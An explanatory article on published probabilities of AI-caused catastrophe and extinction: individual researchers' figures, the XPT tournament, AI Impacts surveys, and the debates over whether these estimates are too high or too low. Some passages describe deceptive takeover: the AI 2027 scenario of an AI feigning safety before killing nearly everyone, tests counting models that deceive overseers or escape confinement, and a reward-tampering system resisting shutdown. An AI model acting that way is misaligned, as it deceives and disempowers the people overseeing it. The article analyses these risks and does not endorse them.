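# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe: whether the figures are too high, too low or unusable

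## What is being estimated, and the figures in circulation

Researchers, forecasters and company executives publish estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster for humanity as a whole. An *AI catastrophe* is a disaster caused by AI that exceeds some stated size, such as the death of 10% of humanity. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens to them. Many people in the field have a "p(doom)", their personal probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and they often quote it without a date or definition. The figures range from practically zero to above 95%. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to check the figures against, and people disagree about whether they are too high, too low or not worth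 stating.

### One number, several claims

This disagreement reached the newspapers in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, backed him in a post on X. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and CBS News quoted his estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'* that this was his own view and not the company's. Hubinger later added that the risk from today's models is low.

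Critics responded within days. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction by AI and that no data or model supported the figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it a hunch with a percent sign. By then, people were attributing several different claims to Hubinger. Shendruk gave the date as 2030. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave it as "this decade", perhaps taken from Coxon, who had said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in the post.

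The date alone makes a large difference. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, or 4.4% between September 2026 and the end of 2030. Conversely, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger's remark about current models suggests that he puts most of the risk in the later years, which would make the share before 2031 even smaller.

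Conditions matter as much. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). To get from there to a plain probability, one needs two more numbers:

P(extinction) = P(extinction if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(extinction if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

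Someone might accept Williams's 70% as the risk without a slowdown, put the risk with a slowdown at 10%, and think a slowdown is as likely as not. Their overall estimate would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 40%. They could truthfully give either 70% or 40% as their estimate, depending on whether they were assuming no slowdown.

Most people who give a figure don't say what policy response they assume, which makes the low figures as hard to interpret as the high ones. A reader of the commentator Richard Hanania's newsletter pointed out that some optimists must be counting on governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their low figures are not an argument against regulation, because these optimists already assume it will happen. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that a high estimate may frighten people into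 taking precautions that then make the estimate wrong. They read every estimate as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people stay about as committed to reducing the risk as they were when the estimate was made.

Estimates and warnings also differ in the event they describe. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the September argument with a warning of a "meaningful risk" in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The risk he described was a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI systems, which might lead to extinction or to something less severe. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, used another event: AI causing the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article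 reprinted by the Greek site insider.gr.

Researchers can state all of this in advance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, used a five-year horizon, a scenario in which nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, and a severity scale on which "severe" harm goes up to a million deaths. Readers may still distrust the answers, but they know what the experts were asked to estimate.

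### Probabilities without a record

Hubinger's 10% is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly someone expects an event. Rowe and Beard contrast it with a frequency, which comes from counting past cases. Their example of a quantified risk estimate is a one-in-ten-million chance each year that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction will hit the Earth, and past impacts provide some evidence for that number. AI has no past cases to count, so almost everyone who studies existential risk accepts subjective probabilities. Gold grants that they can be useful for comparing beliefs and for updating them as evidence comes in, but he objects that the public mistakes an expert's "10%" for a measurement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same concern about policymakers.

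The usual test of subjective probabilities is *calibration*, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance and about 20 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 10%. A single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction.

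AI catastrophe has no track record, so people estimate its probability from how often similar outcomes occurred in a set of past cases, called a *reference class*. If they treat advanced AI as a new technology, they find many inventions that caused no extinctions, but if they treat it as the arrival of a more capable species, they find many extinctions. Neither class is obviously right, and the choice can determine the estimate before any argument about AI begins.

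A *tail probability* is the probability of a rare, extreme event, here usually below 1%. The published estimates range from tail probabilities to much higher figures. The difference matters because people have far less practice telling 0.1% from 0.01% than telling 10% from 50%.

Getting a probability wrong is also a different mistake from giving it too much weight. Suppose a flood has a 1-in-1,000 chance this year of destroying a house worth $300,000. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the expected loss here is $300. Ann overestimates the risk. She believes the chance is 1 in 100, calculates an expected loss of $3,000 and pays that much for a year's insurance. Ben knows the chance is 1 in 1,000 but overweights it, paying $3,000 because he can't stop picturing the flood. A more accurate flood estimate would correct Ann's mistake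 but not Ben's. Either of them could sensibly pay more than $300 if losing the house meant ruin, but paying ten times as much would need some justification. A critic who says that Hubinger's 10% is far too high accuses him of Ann's mistake. A critic who says that governments should not rearrange the economy over a fraction of a percent is objecting to Ben's mistake, and can accept that the probability is correct.

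### Where the numbers come from

Researchers estimate the probability of natural hazards such as supervolcanoes by extrapolating from past frequencies. They can't do this for human extinction, because it has never happened. Rowe and Beard add that past frequencies understate the risk of the very worst disasters, because nobody would survive to record one.

A second approach is to model a causal chain. The analyst splits the catastrophe into steps (someone builds superhuman systems, the systems pursue the wrong goals, people fail to stop them), gives each a probability and multiplies them together. The result can be reported as a range, which can be uncomfortably wide. Rowe and Beard cite Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which has a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year. Rowe and Beard think this estimate still deserves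 attention because its upper end is as high as 7% a year.

Expert surveys draw on direct knowledge of technical progress, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists their known weaknesses, including that results depend on who chooses to answer and how the question is worded. Researchers have also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers, at about 10%, probably echo the human polls in their training data, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Forecasting tournaments ask people for estimates too, but add debate, scoring and prize money. A third method is to test AI systems directly, by placing a model in a controlled situation and counting how often it deceives its overseers or breaks out of its confinement. This yields real frequencies, but only of behaviour in a test, and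 someone still has to judge how far such behaviour is from a catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate attempt to get careful numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters* (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction from several causes. They also answered dozens of shorter-run questions, which will allow researchers to compare short-range with long-range accuracy as the dates pass.

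Prizes for accurate forecasts about 2100 would come too late to motivate participants. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the bonuses offered instead, which rewarded persuasive rationales and accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. The idea was that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters judgement, and the two groups' forecasts would move closer together.

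They hardly changed their estimates. The median AI expert ended with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster ended at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. For a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, they were 20% and 9%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI.

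Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were patiently weighing clues, but less puzzling if they were mostly looking for confirmation on questions where they would not be embarrassed by the results for generations. As evidence for the second explanation, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how much risk other people would see.

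Participants who commented under FRI's announcement gave a more mundane explanation. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time interest in the question had faded, and working in a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames with hastily written notes. Another repeatedly wished for a phone call. By their account, the tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than its four months and millions of words might suggest.

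The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They had volunteered for a long debate about existential risk, and 51% of them dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is therefore hard to treat as the view of AI scientists in general.

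### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016, with nearly identical questions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* surveyed 2,778 of them. One version of the risk question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Other versions were more specific about how or when the disaster would happen.

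The next wave went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, that about 10% responded, and that 1,580 respondents remained after people invited by mistake were excluded. With the same wording, the median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

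The median had doubled in little more than a year, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few respondents change their minds. Portfolio's figures suggest that something like this happened. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have stayed in single digits if two in every hundred respondents had instead answered below 10%. It is safer to say that researchers had become somewhat more worried, rather than twice as worried.

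The ninety per cent who did not reply might have given higher or lower estimates than those who did. AI Impacts also believes that the sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were well over a year old when they were published, so they predate the events of 2026.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the same question at a book event at Harvard, but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer of 89 attendees fell in the band from 40% to 60%. It is impossible to say how much of the gap is due to the instruction, because the attendees had chosen to come to a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by Soares, who co-wrote the book.

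### The figures side by side

Individuals give the most extreme estimates. Shendruk lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, at above 95% and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%. She lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25% and Sam Altman of OpenAI at "above 0%", which rules out only zero. She also notes that nearly every group in the XPT had members who answered 0%. The Czech site smartmania.cz reports, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and considers that absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of interviews whose makers admit that they found interviewees through their own contacts.

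| Who, and when | Event | By when | Stated condition | Figure | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median 3% (middle half 0.25–12%) | XPT superforecasters |
| XPT, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% | XPT AI experts |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | AI Impacts 2024 |
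| AI Impacts, AI researchers, December 2024 (as Portfolio and Hanania report it) | Same | No date | None | Quartiles 1%, 10%, 25%; mean 18.3% | AI Impacts 2023 |
| Kestin and Soares, event audience, March 2026 | Same | No date | Companies largely unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% before the talk | No other row |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | About 2036 | None | Above 10% | No other row |
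| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | About 2029 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% | No other row |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | No date | None | About 50% | No other row |
| Yudkowsky, undated | "Doom" | No date | None | Above 95% | No other row |
| Altman, undated | "Doom" | No date | None | Above 0% | No other row |

Only two pairs of figures can be compared directly, the pair from the XPT and the pair from the AI Impacts surveys. Everyone in the XPT answered the same question in the same months, so the gap between 3% and 0.38% is a real difference of opinion. The two AI Impacts waves used the same wording but had different respondents.

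The figures in the other rows allow some limited comparisons. Extinction by 2100 is one form of extinction or disempowerment at any time, so nobody can consistently consider it the more likely of the two. The XPT experts' 3% and the surveyed researchers' 5% might therefore come from people with identical beliefs. Hubinger puts extinction by 2036 above 10%, so his probability of extinction by 2100 must also be above 10%. That is more than three times the median XPT AI expert's figure and more than 26 times the median superforecaster's, though both groups answered four years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Williams's 70% is conditional on nobody slowing down, so his overall probability must be at least 0.7 times the chance he gives to that condition, but he would have to say what that chance is.

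## The case that the estimates are too high

Hubinger's probability is more than 300 times the median XPT superforecaster's, even though his date is fourteen years earlier. In 2022 that median was a 0.03% probability that AI would cause extinction by 2050, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. If the superforecasters are roughly right, Hubinger is making Ann's mistake on a very large scale, and many of the AI researchers who answer surveys are making it too.

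### The argument from past frequencies

In the XPT teams' summaries of their members' arguments, sceptics repeatedly said that killing everyone would be hard. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Another doubted that even a "paperclip maximiser" (the stock example of an AI whose only goal is making paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them) would search every small island and jungle village. A third argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down people in remote places than to hunt down raccoons. One team considered extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", meaning how often such events have happened in the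 past.

The sceptics also distrusted predictions about AI. Several teams recalled that AI had not arrived at earlier forecast dates, and one mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose claims about human-level AI had not come true. The sceptics expected people to fight back, and argued that an AI that tried to take over mines, robot factories and the supply of computer chips would face the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and several other countries. Some forecasters thought that well before then, governments would regulate the technology, safety research would grow, and people would refuse to hand critical systems to software they considered risky.

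Much of this applies only to literal extinction. A few thousand people in the rainforest could survive a disaster that permanently ended civilisation, but it would still be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' median for AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, between five and six times their median for extinction. Anyone who accepts the teams' arguments about the Sahara therefore has a reason to lower Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans, but much less reason to lower an answer to the AI Impacts question, which includes permanent disempowerment.

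The main reply is that none of the past cases involved a system more capable than people. Humans have survived plagues and volcanoes, but neither could plan around their defences. The more worried forecasters added that an AI might kill people without seeking them out. One team imagined a system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet to help its servers run. These scenarios are pure speculation, but a loss of oxygen could kill even uncontacted tribes.

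The historical record supports a low estimate only for people who are already confident that AI resembles past technologies. Suppose a forecaster thinks that past technologies imply a 0.1% chance of extinction, but gives a 10% chance that AI is a different kind of thing, for which the risk would be 20%. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that AI is different. If more historical evidence led her to cut the 0.1% to 0.01%, her estimate would fall only to about 2.01%. To reach the superforecasters' 0.38% for 2100 while keeping the 20%, she would have to cut the chance that AI is different from 10% to about 1.4%.

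The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they thought advanced AI was far away. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 was 13%. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world about as much. When they told participants to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The 0.225% is lower than the 0.38% given earlier because only some of the superforecasters took this survey.) For anyone who now expects AGI well before 2070, 1% is therefore the more relevant figure. But the AI experts' median also rose, from 2% to 6%, so the two groups would still disagree about the risk even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

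Some sceptics' arguments don't depend on AGI arriving late. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. But in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he puts extinction by AI in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. He blames the fear on science fiction, which may explain why people find such an extinction so easy to imagine but is little evidence of how probable it is.

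The claim that societies respond to danger is easier to check, because some of the response should be visible by now. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people exaggerate the risk of extinction, but he admits that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to a Chinese report on his views (IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*). A sceptic can answer that the response will grow with the harm. That works for dangers that start small and give people time to react, but many pessimists worry about an AI that gives no warning. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with such a scenario from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. The AI waits until people believe they have made it safe, presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and then kills almost everyone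 in 2030.

The superforecasters did not think their low estimates meant that AI deserved less attention. Hadshar reports that when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share. They gave nuclear weapons more than AI only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

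### Selection and signalling

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high estimates are biased by who produces them. They point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among colleagues who believe the same. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally think it might also do enormous harm. Safety researchers form a smaller and more insular group, in which, they write, a high p(doom) "seems to have become a way to signal one's identity". People who worry about existential risk may also be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring the forecasts would not expose the resulting bias.

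The published figures fit this account reasonably well. The XPT's experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, and they gave higher estimates. But the figures would look the same if people who know more about AI had better reasons to fear it. Expertise in AI and involvement in effective altruism went together in the XPT, so either could explain the gap between the groups.

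The signalling claim would be easier to test. If people inflate their figures to impress their peers, the same people should give lower ones anonymously. Comparing Yudkowsky's public "above 95%" with the surveyed researchers' median of 10% doesn't test this, because Yudkowsky may believe what he says.

The median answer in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was 10%, so about half of the respondents gave that or more. If researchers with such high estimates were twice as likely to respond as the others, only about a third of all those invited would have given 10% or more, and the median would fall below 10%. That is a substantial correction, but about a third of the field would still have estimates of at least 10%. Even a perfectly representative survey would only measure what AI researchers believe, which may be wrong in either direction.

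Selection can also lower the estimates. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the case for doom in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. They begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. People who agreed with those critics would be unlikely to start such a company, and those who have started one have money and self-respect at stake in believing it is safe. This selection is far from complete, though, because some of the people who run the leading AI companies have warned of extinction for years.

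Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that boosters and doomers both end up proclaiming how powerful the technology is. On this account, even people who sell AI might have a motive to give a high number. But critics have described incentives that push estimates in both directions, and nobody has measured any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they entered the field, because there is so little evidence that could change their minds. If so, this applies as much to a forecaster who arrived at 0.01% as to one who arrived at 50%.

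The argument from selection is therefore a good reason not to treat the views of a thousand worried researchers as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, but it doesn't provide a lower estimate to replace theirs.

### Thorstad's "Exaggerating the Risks"

In the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, traces well-known estimates of existential risks to their sources and argues that the sources are too weak to support them. Several of the estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six.

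Climate change is Thorstad's first case. Ord put its existential risk at about 1 in 1,000 over the century. The worst mechanism would be a runaway greenhouse effect that boils away the oceans, but human emissions seem unable to set one off. Extreme warming could make large parts of the tropics too hot to live in, but cooler regions would remain habitable. Failed harvests and flooded cities would cause immense suffering, but it is hard to see how they would kill everyone or prevent civilisation from ever recovering. The remaining risk is mostly that scientists have missed something, which is largely what Ord's 1 in 1,000 allows for. John Halstead, who reviewed the research at book length in 2022, struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Thorstad concludes that Ord's figure is exaggerated.

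Ord's defenders can fairly reply that Halstead's figure leaves out indirect effects, such as a nuclear war between countries under climate stress, and that some allowance for the unknown is reasonable. But anyone who makes such an allowance should be able to explain why it is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to see how they could.

Thorstad then turns to a report on AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. The report relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents have a reason to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objects that this shows only that power would be useful to an AI. A catastrophe requires AI systems to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and he finds little argument that they would.

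Carlsmith could answer that his estimate allows for doubt about this. He gave only a 40% probability to the premise that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy. A step can also be likely even if nobody has a good argument for it yet. Still, if Thorstad is right about the gap, 40% is a guess, and a guess of 4% would be just as justified. This weakens Carlsmith's 5% without showing that the true figure is lower. The climate case is stronger because researchers there examined the mechanisms one at a time and found that most fail.

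The XPT offers a rough way to see whether existential risk estimates shrink in general when other people consider the same dangers. Hadshar sets Ord's figures beside the superforecasters' medians:

| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | XPT superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2.3 |
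| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |

Ord's definition is broader and his period is longer, so his figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters'. The broader definition matters especially for AI, which might leave people alive but powerless. Even so, the two sets of estimates are close for hazards that scientists have studied for decades, and furthest apart for AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The table is compatible with two explanations of this pattern. Thorstad could argue that people give higher estimates when there is little evidence to constrain them, and Ord could argue that superforecasters underestimate new risks.

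### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander published a reply, and Pinker wrote about the subject again at much greater length in November.

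Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker notes that this makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination. He also mocks the date in *AI 2027*, because the year that *AI 2027* called most likely was then about six weeks away. This second point is weaker than it looks, because the scenario doesn't have AI kill people until 2030, and the most likely single year can still be unlikely if the remaining probability is spread over many others.

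Pinker's more serious objection, which Alexander quotes and answers, is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and ends in omniscience. Pinker thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A blogger at Notes from the Circus makes a related complaint in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of humans facing superintelligent machines to gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. The blogger replies that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities would give a machine that kind of power over people.

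Alexander's answer is mostly empirical. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He cites studies that find a general factor of ability in humans, rats, primates and birds, which means that an animal that does well on one kind of task tends to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern. According to a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in their scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. Alexander accepts that today's models are uneven, but expects even their weakest abilities to pass the human level as progress continues.

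Alexander also argues that a vague word can still have clear cases. He recalls a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall), even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

Events since 2022 favour Alexander. That year he and Pinker debated by email whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failings. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and Aaronson's side by its abilities. GPT-3 had failed, for example, to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do easily. IT之家 reports that Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Pinker's doubts about intelligence are therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stay weak, and anyone whose low estimate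 rests on that expectation should raise the estimate.

Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because a high score on every benchmark doesn't mean a model can predict how an untested virus will behave in a human body. An XPT team made the same argument in 2022, writing that a novel pathogen would take "a lot of laboratory experiments" however intelligent its designer was. This is a reason to lower the probability of a sudden attack by an AI that has just become very capable. It is a weaker objection to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the AI has had years of human cooperation and has helped to cure most diseases, so it has presumably had access to laboratories.

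Pinker's other main complaint is that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. If he is right, the AI in the most frightening scenarios has no motive, and the estimates should come down. The standard reply is that no such desire is necessary. One XPT team's AI expert described a system that could tamper with its own reward more easily than earn it. People who noticed would want to switch it off or reprogram it, so the system would have to stop them to keep the reward, even though it had no interest in power for its own sake. This is another example of instrumental convergence, and Thorstad's question about how far a real system would go to avoid being switched off applies here too.

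*Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) reproduces a 2023 message in which Pinker accused people worried about AI extinction of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". A dubious assumption lowers the probability of extinction only if extinction depends on it. For example, an AI might need experiments to develop a new pathogen, but it would not need the pathogen to start a nuclear war. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants to address them with careful engineering and independent oversight. He could consistently put the probability of extinction close to zero and the probability of AI helping someone kill a great many people much higher.

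## The case that the risk is underestimated or neglected

Someone who puts the probability of extinction by AI close to zero must be confident both that the known scenarios won't cause extinction and that the reasoning against them contains no serious mistake. Many people doubt that such confidence is justified, especially since forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. A separate complaint is that society neglects the risk, which could be true even if the low estimates are correct.

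In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues for urgent research and precautions without relying on a high estimate of the risk. His premises are that there is at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. The 1% is only the chance that the technology arrives. If its arrival carried a 10% risk of extinction, the overall probability would be 0.1%, which is below the superforecasters' median for 2100. Many sceptics could therefore accept his premises without changing their estimates, so his argument supports giving the risk more attention but doesn't show that those estimates are too low.

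### Errors in the argument itself

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

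If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were, then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

This is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

A 1% chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood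 the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and his colleagues were mainly interested in particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk of a disaster from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below two in a billion per year of operation. Even if each of the analysis's 30 or so steps had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. A physicist there spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a dangerous black hole, but nobody's reasoning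 is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

Some estimates of the risk to humanity are open to the same criticism. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about 1 in 10 million. The commenter started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, around a million years, which implies a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade. But no other mammal has built advanced AI. If there is a 5% chance that this makes other mammals a poor guide, and a 1% risk of extinction in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times the commenter's guess. The XPT participants who answered 0% have a similar problem, because even a seemingly perfect argument that extinction is impossible might be wrong.

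This reasoning changes the other estimates much less. The superforecasters' 0.38% was meant to be their overall estimate, so if it already allowed for error, adding a further allowance would count the same doubt twice. Adding a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%, and it lowers a very high one. Suppose Yudkowsky's argument implies a 95% chance of doom but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%.

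One objection is that the last input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little to base it on. In the example above, changing this input from one in a thousand to one in a billion would bring the total back to one in a billion, so the whole increase depends on it. There is often no reason to expect disaster when a safety argument fails. If an engineer finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge, the bridge may still be as safe as most others.

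Another objection is that the same reasoning can inflate the probability of anything people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, although an argument that aliens will stay away could also contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues discuss the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it also means that the formula isn't enough for AI, because someone first has to show that there is a plausible mechanism.

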